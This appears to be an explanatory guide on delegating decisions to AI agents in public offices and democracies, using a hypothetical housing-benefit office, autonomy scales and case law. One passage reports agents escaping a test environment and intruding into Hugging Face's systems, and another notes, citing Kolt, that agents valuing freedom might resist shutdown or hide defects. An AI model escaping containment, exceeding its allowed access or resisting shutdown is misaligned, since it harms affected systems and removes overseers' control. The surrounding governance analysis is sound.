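# How to use AI agents in markets, organisations and government while keeping human autonomy and democratic control

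## What it means to give an AI agent a place in an institution

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps with limited human direction, taking actions such as sending messages, changing records or making payments. Most current agents combine a large language model, the kind of AI that runs a chatbot, with software that lets the model use tools such as a web browser, a case file or a payment system. Someone states a goal and some limits, and the agent works out the steps. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a working paper, uses a driverless taxi to show why this is useful. A rider who had to specify every manoeuvre would have little use for the taxi, and the car must sometimes avoid a collision too quickly for anyone to consult a controller. Leaving such decisions to an agent also reduces human control.

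Markets, companies and public offices are institutions, meaning lasting sets of rules and roles that organise what people may do and decide. AI agents are starting to take on roles in them. *Governing with agentic AI* (OECD Working Group on Agentic AI in Government, 2026) describes a move in government from systems that answer officials' questions to systems that act. The working group's members, who come from governments in different parts of the world, think these capabilities are growing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

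### A role is more than a tool

A hypothetical city office receives 20,000 applications for housing benefit a month, roughly 950 each working day. Housing benefit is public money that helps people on low incomes pay their rent. The caseworkers already use an AI tool that summarises tenancy agreements. The office now wants an agent to read the documents, decide who qualifies and for how much, and send the money.

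A bad summary does harm only if a caseworker relies on it, but a bad decision by the paying agent means a household's rent goes unpaid. If the agent gets one file in a hundred wrong, 200 households a month are affected, and some of their landlords will not wait. Applicants must deal with the agent because no other office pays the benefit, and so must the landlords who confirm the rent and the caseworkers whose files the agent changes. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that claims of trust have to scale with what a system can change and how hard the change is to undo. On that measure, the summariser and the paying agent have little in common, even if both use the same language model.

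A role also outlasts any single job. In the usual multi-agent set-up, a planning program splits a goal into parts, starts an agent for each and discards the agents afterwards. *MiniCorp* (2026) describes a company of AI agents in which the roles exist before the work arrives and continue from one period to the next. Each role consists only of the business data it is responsible for and the types of decision it may propose. The designers prescribe no procedure, standard of evidence, deadline or rule for referring a matter upwards. A benefit office would have to add most of these, because applicants are entitled to a decision based on proper evidence and made within a reasonable time.

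### Capability, autonomy and authority

An agent's capability, autonomy and authority are easy to confuse. Capability is what the agent can do well. Autonomy is how much it does without a human directing or approving its actions. Authority is what it is allowed to do on behalf of its principal, the person or body it acts for.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy separately from its capability. A highly capable agent that must consult its user before every action has little autonomy, while a weak one can run unattended if the job is simple and well bounded. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, by which they mean how much an agent's tools let it do. An agent that runs all day without supervision but can only call a calculator has a lot of autonomy and little agency. *Autonomy and Agency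 in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that regulation limits the two in different places. Closing a database to the agent reduces its agency, and reserving a decision for an official reduces its autonomy. The paper treats low autonomy in high-stakes work as a design choice, often a good one, rather than a defect.

A product demonstration cannot show what an AI agent has the authority to do. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) draws on agency law, which covers people who act for others, to observe that an agent is permitted to use its power for fewer purposes than it could. The benefit agent may be able to search an applicant's social media, but a high score on a document-reading test does not establish whether it is allowed to, or whether it should pay without a signature.

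Feng and colleagues name their five levels by the role left to the user. The last column applies them to the benefit office.

| Level and user's role | Who does what | The user's means of control | In the benefit office |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | Full control of the workflow | A caseworker decides the file and has the agent look up the rent |
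| 2, collaborator | Both plan and both carry out tasks | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time | The agent checks income while the caseworker checks the tenancy |
| 3, consultant | The agent plans and acts over long stretches and asks for advice | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over | The agent works the file and asks how to treat irregular earnings |
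| 4, approver | The agent stops only for obstacles it cannot resolve and for consequential actions | Approves, rejects or supplies what is missing | The agent drafts the decision and a caseworker signs |
| 5, observer | The agent makes all decisions and finds its own way round obstacles | Activity logs and an emergency off-switch | The agent decides and pays while a caseworker watches a screen |

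The difference between level 3 and level 4 is important, though it looks small. Feng and colleagues illustrate all five levels with a user who wants a report on the economic effects of generative AI. A level 3 agent may ask what the user needs from the report, while a level 4 agent picks a format and asks the user to approve it. Feng and colleagues worry that users in this position will lose interest and approve things without checking them. How often reviewers do this matters greatly for the design of human oversight. At level 5 the user can only stop the agent entirely and has no way to correct its work.

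Feng and colleagues think level 1 suits high-stakes work that requires expertise, and level 4 suits large numbers of lower-stakes decisions. Housing benefit decisions are hard to place because there are many of them and each has high stakes for a household. An office might well set different levels for different actions, giving the agent more freedom to chase a missing payslip than to refuse a claim.

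One weakness of the scale for institutions is that it defines the user as whoever issues the request, human or AI. A level 4 agent could therefore have another AI system as its approver, with no person in the process. A related problem, raised in *From Tool to Agent* (2026), is that the person who works with an agent is not always the one who chose its level, gains from it or bears responsibility for the results. In the benefit office, the caseworker is the user, the head of the office chose the level, and the applicant is affected by the outcome. An auditor learns little from "level 4" without also knowing who approves the agent's actions and who decided that approval was enough.

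The compendium *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sorts other scales into those that grade the agent's performance of tasks, those that grade the agent's role and those that grade the user's role. It reports that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, but this depends on a strict meaning of "fully". The top level of one of its scales is a system that performs all tasks without oversight or control. An agent that works through a single queue of tasks unattended falls far short of that level but can still do a lot of damage.

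Feng and colleagues also propose autonomy certificates, in which an outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may run. A new tool or setting would void the certificate, since either can change when the agent involves its user. Such certificates are not an established practice, but the same reasoning applies to any office that adds a payment function to an agent it approved for reading documents.

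The distinction between task autonomy and role autonomy applies at every level. Task autonomy is the ability to carry out a given task without direction, while role autonomy includes choosing the tasks. The benefit agent shows task autonomy when it decides a file it has been given. It would show role autonomy if it noticed that 300 tenants of one landlord reported the same rent and, without being assigned the job, opened an investigation into all of them. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), which concerns supply chains, describes how agents move from executing predefined activities to making the plans and creating the tasks as their autonomy rises. An office can allow this shift without deciding to, by wording the agent's goal more broadly.

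### What an agent can damage

Human autonomy is people's ability to form their own aims and act on them. For a people as a whole, it is the ability to govern itself. Accountability has a narrower meaning than its everyday use suggests. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), a study of European governance, defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These consequences may be informal. An ombudsman, for example, often has no power to punish but still gets people redress. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only supplying information.

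Under this definition, publishing the agent's logs is not accountability, because no particular forum has to examine them. Nor is consulting residents before the launch, because that comes before the conduct that someone must answer for. The agent can produce an explanation and reply to questions, but it has nothing to lose from the forum's verdict, so the actor has to be a person or an organisation.

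Democratic oversight is the control of public power by elected bodies, courts, auditors and the public. Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) argue that setting the agenda, forming a common will and making the final decision lose their worth when a people outsources them. If they are right, democratic oversight also sets a limit on delegation to AI agents.

An agent can damage any one of these and leave the other two standing. Three invented cases show how.

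Tenants in the city used to choose whether the benefit went to them or straight to the landlord. The agent now chooses for them, because past files suggest that paying landlords prevents arrears. The council voted for this in public, and the head of the office can defend it before any tribunal. Tenants have still lost autonomy, because they no longer make this decision about their own money.

A company's AI purchasing agent drops a supplier. The log records the action but not the reason, the manager who answers to the board cannot explain it, and the developer denies any fault. Accountability has been lost, because the board cannot learn the reason by questioning the manager. The case involves neither public power nor anyone's private choices.

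Shortly before an election, a mayor tells the benefit agent to process files from closely contested districts first. Everyone still receives the right sum and makes the same choices as before, and the officials who run the agent answer to the mayor for every step, but the council and the auditors never find out. Before the agent was introduced, dozens of caseworkers would have had to carry out that order, and any of them might have disclosed it.

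### Why the usual restraints work poorly

Delegating work has always carried risks, which economists study as the principal-agent problem. The agent, a human in the original theory, knows things the principal does not and has its own aims. A job candidate knows her weaknesses better than the employer does, and once hired, she knows better how carefully she has worked. Employers respond with performance-based pay, supervision, and the threat of dismissal or a bad reputation.

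Kolt finds that the problem also arises with AI agents, but that many of the remedies do not work for them. A buyer can hardly tell in advance whether a general-purpose agent will cope with a specialised job, and may struggle to tell afterwards whether it did. Aims also diverge, though here the cause is the gap between the instruction and what the principal wanted. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, but does not specify which goods it may sell, to whom or by what methods. An instruction to "clear the backlog" also leaves too much open, because the quickest way to clear a backlog of benefit claims is to reject every incomplete form.

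Pay does not motivate an AI agent, which by default has no use for money. Fines, prison and disgrace fail for the same reason. Developers could try to build in a concern for wealth or survival, but Kolt points out that an agent with its own money to protect would have a conflict of interest with its principal, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. DeBardeleben adds that such an agent might hide its defects. Engineers can retrain, restrict or withdraw an agent after a failure, but that prospect does not influence the agent while it is deciding, as the prospect of losing a career influences a caseworker.

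Supervision carries over better to AI agents, but they work faster than people can follow, and other AI agents set to watch them may share their faults. Kolt also sees advantages over supervising human staff. An agent can keep detailed records of everything it does, and researchers can run experiments on it that no employee would tolerate.

Kolt's further claim, that problems with AI agents often stem from a lack of competence whereas those with humans stem from motivation, has held up less well. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber-attack tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to DeBardeleben, they took roughly 17,600 actions over several days. The agents did not lack skill, and on the available evidence they kept pursuing their assigned goal after the containment failed. DeBardeleben therefore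 looks for accountability among the people who set the goal, reduced the model's refusals and relied on that containment.

The law holds the manufacturer and the airline responsible for what an autopilot does, and some might argue that AI agents raise nothing new and the same approach is enough for them. DeBardeleben accepts most of this argument. The benefit office should too, because it is the actor in Bovens's sense and cannot pass that position to a program. But liability affects what an agent does only through the measures the organisation takes beforehand. If the office has not set spending limits, checks and usable records before the first payment, a court judgment will compensate some tenants after they have been evicted.

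### An actor that also makes rules

The comparison with an employee leaves out that an AI agent is an institution as well as an actor. Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue in *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* that algorithms are institutions because they supply rules that structure how people interact and influence who gets what. An AI agent supplies such rules and also acts under them.

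Suppose the agent in the benefit office tends to ask self-employed applicants for twelve months of bank statements, where the regulation requires only "evidence of income". A caseworker may have the same habit, but other caseworkers have different ones, so an applicant may be asked for something else next time. The agent repeats its habit in every file, so the city now has a twelve-month rule that no council adopted and no official wrote down.

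Almeida and colleagues object to the common response of building more automated systems to control the agents, which they think leaves even less room for human judgement. They want humans to define and record each agent's objectives, so that anyone can trace responsibility back to a person, and they want people to lead the audits. Their argument is conceptual, without measurements, and it does not show how human auditors could keep up with the volume of agents' work. A written objective would not have caught the twelve-month rule either, because the rule arose while the objective was being carried out. To catch it, someone would have to look for patterns across files.

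In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) argues that when many agents interact, how well they behave depends on the institutions around them as well as on each model. Törnberg proposes to test this by running matched populations of agents under different rules. This is still a research programme, so for now an office has to choose its rules without the results.

### The order of the work

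The benefit office should first settle which decisions an agent may take, because no later safeguard can fix a delegation that was wrong from the start. It then needs a legal basis for the agent's actions and a named human who answers for them. It needs both before it can sensibly set the agent's limits, including the orders the agent must refuse even from its own principal. Next, it should design human oversight around the mistakes that are still possible within those limits, and then set out the notice, reasons and appeal that applicants receive.

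Much of this carries over to other settings, but each has its own difficulties. Shopping agents bargain with strangers who may have better agents, company agents may end up managing people, and a government that runs largely on agents loses the many officials who could once refuse or report a bad order. In every setting, the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent, also needs a way to notice failure and withdraw the agent. The benefit office must therefore keep enough trained staff to handle 20,000 applications in a month when the agent is switched off.

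## Deciding which decisions may be handed over

In a democracy, voters leave lawmaking to legislators, legislators leave the details to agencies, and agencies rely on experts whose work few citizens could check. Lazar and Cuéllar accept this delegation and see no decisive reason to exclude AI agents from it. They object only to outsourcing three functions: setting the agenda, forming a common will and making the final decision.

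### What a people has to do for itself

The argument starts from the claim that taking part in politics has value beyond its results. People who take part show how much they care, learn from the experience, and reduce the risk that a go-between will water down what they want. Citizens also have reason to include one another, and admitting a stand-in does not include the person it represents. Suppose a city never hears from tenants who don't speak the official language, and builds an agent from survey data to speak for them at public meetings. The council might get a fair idea of the tenants' views, but the tenants themselves would still not be taking part.

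Lazar and Cuéllar add that forming a common agenda changes the people who take part. Someone might come to a meeting to get the road outside her house mended, listen to a neighbour who uses a wheelchair, and leave thinking about pavements. They see much of the meeting's value in this change of view. If it served only to find where existing preferences overlap, software could do that more cheaply.

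The last premise is that a democracy has to settle deep conflicts of interest, and those who lose have reason to accept the result only if they can see how it came about and challenge it. The procedure must therefore be simple. Anyone can follow a vote count, but hardly anyone could trace how a deep-learning system reached a result, even if the developer published every number inside it.

They conclude from these premises that people must perform all three functions themselves. They think democracy is mainly a fair way of settling competing claims, and that enthusiasts for "computational democracy" mistake it for a way of finding out what the electorate supports.

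The premise about losers can be partly tested by experiment. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 181 online workers saw decisions on subjects such as the minimum wage, including some that went against their stated preferences. Those who could explore a display of where other participants stood, with recordings of the experiences behind their views, rated the decisions as more legitimate and the other participants as more rational, though they were not consistently more willing to talk to them. So losers do seem to care about reasons. But the ratings rose even though a language model had estimated the positions on the display, which is an opaque step. The decisions also had no consequences, and a persuasive display might make a decision feel legitimate to people who ought to fight it.

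A different weakness of the claim about shared agendas is that most citizens never go to such meetings. A supporter of AI delegation can fairly ask for it to be compared with politics as it is, including low turnout and well-funded lobbies. Lazar and Cuéllar would answer that these problems are a reason to improve participation, but that may take decades, and AI agents are already in use.

### Three ways an agent can help

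Agents can still do plenty when people keep the core functions. Lazar and Cuéllar propose three roles. As a cognitive prosthetic, an agent helps someone act on aims she already has, or work out what her aims should be. For example, it might pick out the parts of a 400-page planning proposal that affect her street. As a shield, it protects her from surveillance, manipulation and cyberattack. As an advocate, it asserts her rights, for instance when a rich opponent uses lawsuits to wear her down. Lazar and Cuéllar expect advocates to work best for groups, such as a tenants' association that lacks the staff to attend every hearing.

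In each role, the agent helps people take part themselves. In the hypothetical benefit office, an agent acting as a tenant's advocate could help her find the regulation that the office overlooked and draft her appeal, but she would still decide whether to appeal.

Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, is less hopeful about personal AI assistants. Few people can build their own, so they would depend on whoever does. He also points to chess, where teams of a human and a computer once played better than either alone. The strongest human players were not the best team members, because they overruled the computer too often. If people do best by deferring to an assistant, citizens may end up receiving its advice without shaping anything themselves. These concerns are a good reason to ask who pays for an AI advocate and whose instructions it follows, though a tenant who would otherwise have missed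 the appeal deadline is still better off with one.

### Decisions that nobody can follow

Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in public decisions. Such a system can arise without anyone seizing power. He worries about hiddenness, the collection and use of people's data without their knowledge or consent. He thinks opacity is at least as serious a concern, because the reasoning behind a decision may be beyond human understanding.

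He judges the legitimacy of a public decision by both its results and the procedure behind it. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. He concludes that this reliance threatens legitimacy even when the results are good.

Which decisions a government may hand to an algorithm depends largely on how much citizens are entitled to understand about them. Danaher argues that telling taxpayers an algorithm picks out likely tax evaders is not enough. A state that coerces people must treat them as moral equals, so it must let them examine the factors that count against them, though not every technical detail. He doubts that governments will build systems that allow this, because trade secrets and official secrecy protect many algorithms, the outputs of machine-learning systems often cannot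 be explained, and each new program runs on top of many older ones. Human review may not help much either, because if only specialists can understand the system, the public will be ruled by specialists instead of algorithms.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* replies that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. The paper doubts that algorithms are subject to such duties in the relevant way. A benefit office certainly is, whichever tool it uses, so the reply is useful mainly for its point about rights. If the office refuses a tenant without giving reasons she can use, she cannot contest the refusal, and that wrongs her. If she learns that the agent counted a one-off redundancy payment as monthly income, she can dispute the decision without understanding language models. The reason she is given has to be the real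 one, because a language model can write a plausible reason for any decision, including one it reached on other grounds.

### The case for handing decisions over

Real offices are often short of staff, but critics sometimes compare AI agents with an official who is patient, fair and able to explain everything. Danaher takes the threat of algocracy seriously but argues against simply resisting it. Tax authorities lack people, and their staff cannot always see connections between separate pools of financial data. In some fields, algorithms have predicted outcomes better than human experts.

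Delay also harms applicants. If the benefit office can decide only 18,000 of its 20,000 monthly applications, the backlog reaches 12,000 after six months, and a new applicant waits about three weeks before anyone opens her file, while her rent falls due. A faster agent could prevent more evictions than the caseworkers even if it made slightly more mistakes, provided the office corrected them quickly.

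Officials can be opaque too. A caseworker may not know why one applicant struck her as dishonest, and an auditor cannot find out either. Danaher reports an argument by the legal scholar Tal Zarsky that automation can protect minorities from officials' unconscious bias, and that members of a majority may prefer human judgement because it favours them. Danaher does not endorse this argument, since programmers can build the same biases into a system, but he thinks careful design could reduce them. An agent gains nothing from a bribe, but whoever controls its instructions can corrupt every case at once, as the mayor did by putting closely contested districts first.

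This case rests more on reasoning than on measurement, and a good prediction is only one part of a good decision. An office can compare an agent with its caseworkers by giving the agent and a fresh group of them the same set of its own past files, then having a senior panel review both sets of decisions without knowing who made them. The sample must be large enough, because at an error rate of one in a hundred, 500 files would produce about five errors, too few to distinguish a good agent from one that makes twice as many. With 2,000 files, the two agents would make about 20 and 40 errors, a difference much less likely to be due to luck.

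### How far each argument extends

In a routine decision, such as renewing a parking permit, the rule and the facts settle the answer. Lazar and Cuéllar's argument hardly applies, because renewing a permit doesn't involve forming a common will. Danaher's argument does apply, because the state can fine people who park without a permit, but the office can easily address it by stating the rule and the fact that decided the case. The argument for delegation is strongest for routine decisions, because they have a right answer and nobody benefits from waiting for it.

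Discretionary decisions are harder. Legislators write phrases such as "reasonable rent" and "exceptional hardship" because they cannot foresee every case, and whoever applies the phrase makes a little policy each time. An agent makes the same policy in every file, as with the twelve months of bank statements. That consistency benefits tenants in similar situations. It is often unclear whether the agent is also more accurate than the caseworkers, because people disagree about what hardship is. An office can get some of the consistency without an agent by writing down how staff should read the phrase, and a person then chooses the reading.

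The argument from accuracy fails for the choice of public aims. In the philosopher David Estlund's analysis, which Danaher sets out, rule by the knowledgeable depends on the premise that outcomes are right or wrong independently of the procedure that produced them. If a city must choose between a library and a bus route, there is no record against which to check the answer. Some philosophers think such questions do have right answers, but they would still have to convince the residents who wanted the bus, and Lazar and Cuéllar's premise about losers concerns those residents.

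### Agents that vote or deliberate for a citizen

Some people want to escape this limit by giving every citizen a personal agent. *One Person, One Bot* (Lavi, 2025) proposes agents that reflect their owners' political views and vote on every bill, which would bring back direct democracy without requiring anyone to read the bills. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) develops a related idea from César Hidalgo, in which a personal agent could express a voter's view on each policy separately. At present, a voter who likes one party's tax policy and another's school policy has to choose one party's whole bundle of policies.

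The result then depends on how well the agent can predict her choices. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates' programmes. Gudiño-Rosero trained six language models on data from half the volunteers and had them predict the choices of the other half from facts such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In most comparisons, the models were also more accurate than simply assuming that people always choose their own side's proposals. But they predicted conservatives and centrists less well than liberals, and people without a college education less well than graduates, so an assembly of such agents would represent some citizens worse than others. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

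*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested whether more personal data would solve this problem. It used "digital twins", language models that each received one person's answers to more than 500 questions. The people and their twins then answered the same new questions in 19 studies on politics and many other subjects.

| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy (1 is perfect) | Correlation with the person's answers |
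|---|---|---|
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |

The personal data added little to the twins' accuracy. It improved the correlation, but 0.20 is still weak, so the twins captured little of what makes one person differ from another. Two earlier studies had reported that twins reached 85% and 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduce their own answers. Peng and colleagues point out that the second study did not compare its twins with a model that had only demographic data, and that both studies used well-known questions that might have been in the models' training data.

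This sameness also appears in practice. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents interview their users, remember what they learn, and later join debates by themselves. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike (average similarity 0.745) than those they wrote after a fresh interview on the topic (0.649). Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but in one debate 36 of 54 opinions written from memory opened with the same phrase. Agents with longer profiles of their users did not write more distinctive opinions. These results suggest that the model's own leanings fill the gaps in what it knows about the user.

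People do not reject such agents outright. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for 746 participants to help divide a budget for AI safety: joining a discussion, sending an agent to it, and giving their views to a single AI system that then decided. Most preferred to join the discussion themselves, and the single system came last. Sending an agent closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between using the single system and joining the discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

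Participants also changed their views more when they joined the discussion themselves than when they sent an agent. This supports the claim that deliberation changes those who take part, but only weakly, because the other members of the discussion were AI agents playing invented people, and no citizen listened to another.

Anthis and colleagues also found a problem of equality. In 5,947 simulated discussions, an agent had more influence on the final budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less, and influence also varied with the underlying model. When agents discuss or bargain before voting, citizens with pushier agents therefore have more influence than others. Lavi's bots would avoid this problem because they would only vote, and each vote would count once.

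*Fair Voting Methods as a Catalyst for Democratic Resilience* (2025) studies a narrower use, in which AI representatives stand in for people who abstain. The representatives' errors can easily change the result under simple majority voting, but have less effect under the alternatives that the study calls fair voting methods. A city that wants to experiment with such representatives should consider this when choosing a voting method. However, no voting method can establish that the abstainers wanted anyone to stand in for them, and some will have abstained on purpose.

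### Why an accurate prediction is not consent

Even if a bank could predict with certainty that a customer would accept a loan, it would still need her signature, because the signature binds her and she could have withheld it. A vote is the same kind of act. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) adds that voters decide for themselves how their preferences become numbers, under the rule of one person, one vote, whereas an AI system infers the numbers from what people have said, by a process that hardly anyone can interpret. That process lacks the informed consent on which, according to the paper, legitimacy depends.

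The best reply is that a citizen could consent once, by appointing an agent, much as voters elect a legislator without approving each of her votes. The citizen could also dismiss the agent at any time, whereas a legislator usually stays until the next election. This argument would succeed if people watched what their agents did. On Habermolt, users could correct anything an agent had written for them, yet Low and colleagues found that only 8 of the 91 users who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the site ever revised one. Those corrections changed only the agent's future contributions. Opponents and journalists also have strong reasons to scrutinise a legislator's public votes, while few people have a reason to check one citizen's agent among millions.

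An agent that votes based on last year's interview with its owner also leaves out any change of mind that this year's debate would have caused. Low and colleagues leave open whether delegated deliberation can change the people it represents. Farrell and Han (2025), in *AI and Democratic Publics*, argue that research on using AI to aggregate opinions makes strong and often unstated assumptions about how democracy works. One such assumption is that people have already formed the opinions to be collected.

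On present evidence, a government should not count an agent's output as a citizen's vote. An agent may reasonably advise its owner before she votes. It could also give a council a rough idea of what absent residents might think, if the council labels this as an estimate and still asks the residents themselves.

### A test for delegation

These arguments raise five questions, about contested values, discretion, coercion, reversibility and explanation. The table applies them to four decisions in the hypothetical city. The answers come from reasoning about typical cases, and an office should expect to revise them.

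| Question | Renewing a parking permit | Granting housing benefit | Removing a child from a family | Setting budget priorities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people disagree about the values at stake? | Hardly, once the council has set the rules | Somewhat, over what counts as hardship | Yes, over what makes a home good enough | Yes, throughout |
| How much does the rule leave to judgement? | Almost nothing | Some, as with irregular earnings | A great deal | Nearly everything |
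| Can the person refuse or go elsewhere? | Often, at some cost | No, no other office pays | No | No, but she can vote the council out |
| Can the city undo a mistake? | Within days | A wrong payment, mostly; a refusal that led to eviction, no | It cannot give back the lost time | In part, in the next budget |
| Can it give the real reasons? | Yes | Yes, for the calculation | A social worker can; a risk score alone cannot | Yes, but they will not end the disagreement |
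| Who should decide? | The agent, with unusual cases for an official | The agent for clear grants, a caseworker for the rest | Social workers and a court | The elected council |

The answers should not be added up. If a decision resolves a conflict over values, people must make it, whatever the answers to the other questions. If it is coercive and hard to undo, an official must make it, and the agent may only prepare the file. For all other decisions, the agent may decide cases that the rule settles, as long as the office can give the real reasons for the outcome. An official must decide cases that need judgement.

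Ordinary parking permit applications can clearly be handed to an agent. It checks the address, the vehicle and the fee, and a driver it wrongly turns down can have her permit by the end of the week. If a carer needs to park outside a patient's home but does not fit the rule, the application should go to a person. The number and price of permits are political questions, and an agent that adjusted them to shorten the queue would be making policy.

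Housing benefit decisions have to be split between the agent and caseworkers. The agent may grant clear claims, where a mistake costs public money. A caseworker should handle refusals, reductions and any claim that requires judgement, because a household wrongly refused can lose its home. If 70% of claims are clear, the agent decides 14,000 a month and caseworkers see about 285 files a working day instead of 950. Reclaiming an overpayment from a poor family is coercive, so the five questions have to be answered separately for it. Sorting the files is also a decision, because applicants in the caseworkers' queue wait longer. If most self-employed people end up there, the office will have unintentionally given them a slower service.

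An agent should never decide to remove a child from their family. Removal is extremely coercive, a young child cannot get back the months lost to a wrong decision, and families and officials disagree about what good care looks like. Human bias is a strong reason to use an agent to check these decisions, since a prejudiced social worker can do terrible harm. The agent could search past cases for similar families whom officials treated differently, while people still make the judgement. Delay is a reason to use an agent that reads incoming reports at night and wakes the duty officer when one looks urgent.

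The council should not hand budget priorities over to agents, because the whole decision is about values. This holds even though budget priorities would get a fairly good average score, since the council can change them next year and give its reasons in public. Agents can still estimate what each option would cost, translate the proposals, and help residents write objections. The council should be careful about asking for more. If it tells an agent to draft a budget that residents will accept, it has handed over the agenda, because councillors will vote on the draft without considering the options the agent left out.

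## Giving the agent a legal basis and a responsible human

A public office can use only the powers that the law gives it. Housing benefit legislation sets out who qualifies and which body decides, and a court may set aside a decision by anyone else, even if the amount was right. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court quashed the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams's two convictions from the 1970s for trying to escape from internment, because the law required the Secretary of State to consider his detention personally and a junior minister had done so instead.

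If the hypothetical city lets its agent grant 14,000 clear claims a month, the city needs a law under which those grants count as its own decisions, and a person who is responsible for them.

### Whose decision it is when a machine decides

During the Second World War the British government requisitioned a factory belonging to Carltona, a food company. The Commissioners of Works had the power to do this, but an official had signed the notice, and the company argued that the Commissioners had never considered the matter. The Court of Appeal disagreed in *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943). Lord Greene reasoned that ministers have far too many functions to perform in person, so the law treats an official's decision as the minister's own, and the minister answers to Parliament for it. A minister who gave important work to someone too junior would have to answer for that choice as well.

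No leading British case settles whether the Carltona principle covers AI agents. A government might argue that it does, since an agent, like an official, works under a minister's authority and the minister can still answer to Parliament. But Lord Greene had responsible officials in mind, people whom a minister can question and discipline and who can object to an order. Parliament avoided the question for social security by passing section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998, which allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's decisions if an officer is responsible for its operation. English councils have a further problem, because they delegate mainly under the Local Government Act 1972. That Act lets a council hand its functions to a committee, an officer or another council, and an AI agent is none of these.

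Germany has had a general rule since 2017. Section 35a of its Administrative Procedure Act lets an authority issue a fully automated decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose between several lawful outcomes. They have a margin of assessment when they apply an open-ended standard and the courts review the result only in part, as with some examination marks. A vague phrase such as "reasonable rent" does not by itself rule out automation, because German courts normally review in full how an authority interprets such phrases.

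Housing benefit in Germany falls under a looser rule, section 31a of the tenth book of the Social Code. It allows full automation wherever there is no reason for an official to handle the individual case, but obliges the office to consider relevant facts that the automatic procedure would miss, such as a tenant's explanation in a covering letter that her employer has just gone bankrupt. Legislators wrote both rules mainly for conventional programs that calculate a result from completed fields. Judging whether a payslip is genuine is less mechanical, and an office should not assume that the rules allow an agent to do it without an official.

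The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) shows that when the law is unclear, a person who relies on a computer-generated letter can lose. Mr Pintarich owed tax and interest. A tax officer entered information into a template, which generated a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum in full settlement, interest included. The officer did not read the letter before it went out. Pintarich paid the lump sum on time, and the tax office then asked for more interest. Two of the three judges in the Full Federal Court sided with the tax office. In their view, a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion as well as an outward expression of it, and no officer had concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Kerr dissented, arguing that the legal idea of a decision has to keep up with the way offices now make decisions, and that officials should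 not be able to disown a letter that looks like a decision by saying they had not meant to make one.

Under the majority's test, a tenant who received an award letter from the benefit office's agent might sign a lease and then learn that no decision had been made. Australian social security law prevents this by treating the decisions of approved computer programs as decisions of the responsible Secretary.

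An express provision of this kind is the safest basis in all of these systems, but it only establishes who made the decision. The rule the program applies must also be lawful. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, officials used averaged annual income to reclaim benefits from people whose earnings had varied from week to week. The government later conceded that these averages were not a sufficient legal basis for the debts.

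### Albania's virtual minister

In January 2025 Albania's National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) launched a chatbot called Diella to help people use the state's online portal, e-Albania. By September it had recorded 972,000 interactions, according to a government web page quoted in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*. That month Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would join his cabinet and gradually take over public procurement.

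Lajmifundit's *Detaje/ Si qeveria Rama 4 do t'ia kalojë prokurimet publike, Inteligjencës Artificiale* reported that under the plan, 95% of procurement would go through AI, officials would no longer take part in evaluating bids, and one official would sign at the end. Rama promised tenders that were "100% incorruptible". The signing official would be an approver on the scale of Feng and colleagues, but would have little basis for approving or rejecting anything.

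The legal text covered much less than the announcement. Article 2 of the presidential decree of 12 September 2025 made Rama prime minister and, in the translation published by AI World, gave him "the responsibilities for the establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister, Diella. A decree on the rest of the cabinet repeated this three days later. The decrees do not settle who decides a tender in which Diella takes part, or whom a losing bidder should sue. According to an EFE news agency report published by Uruguay's El País as *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, the government never designated a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions.

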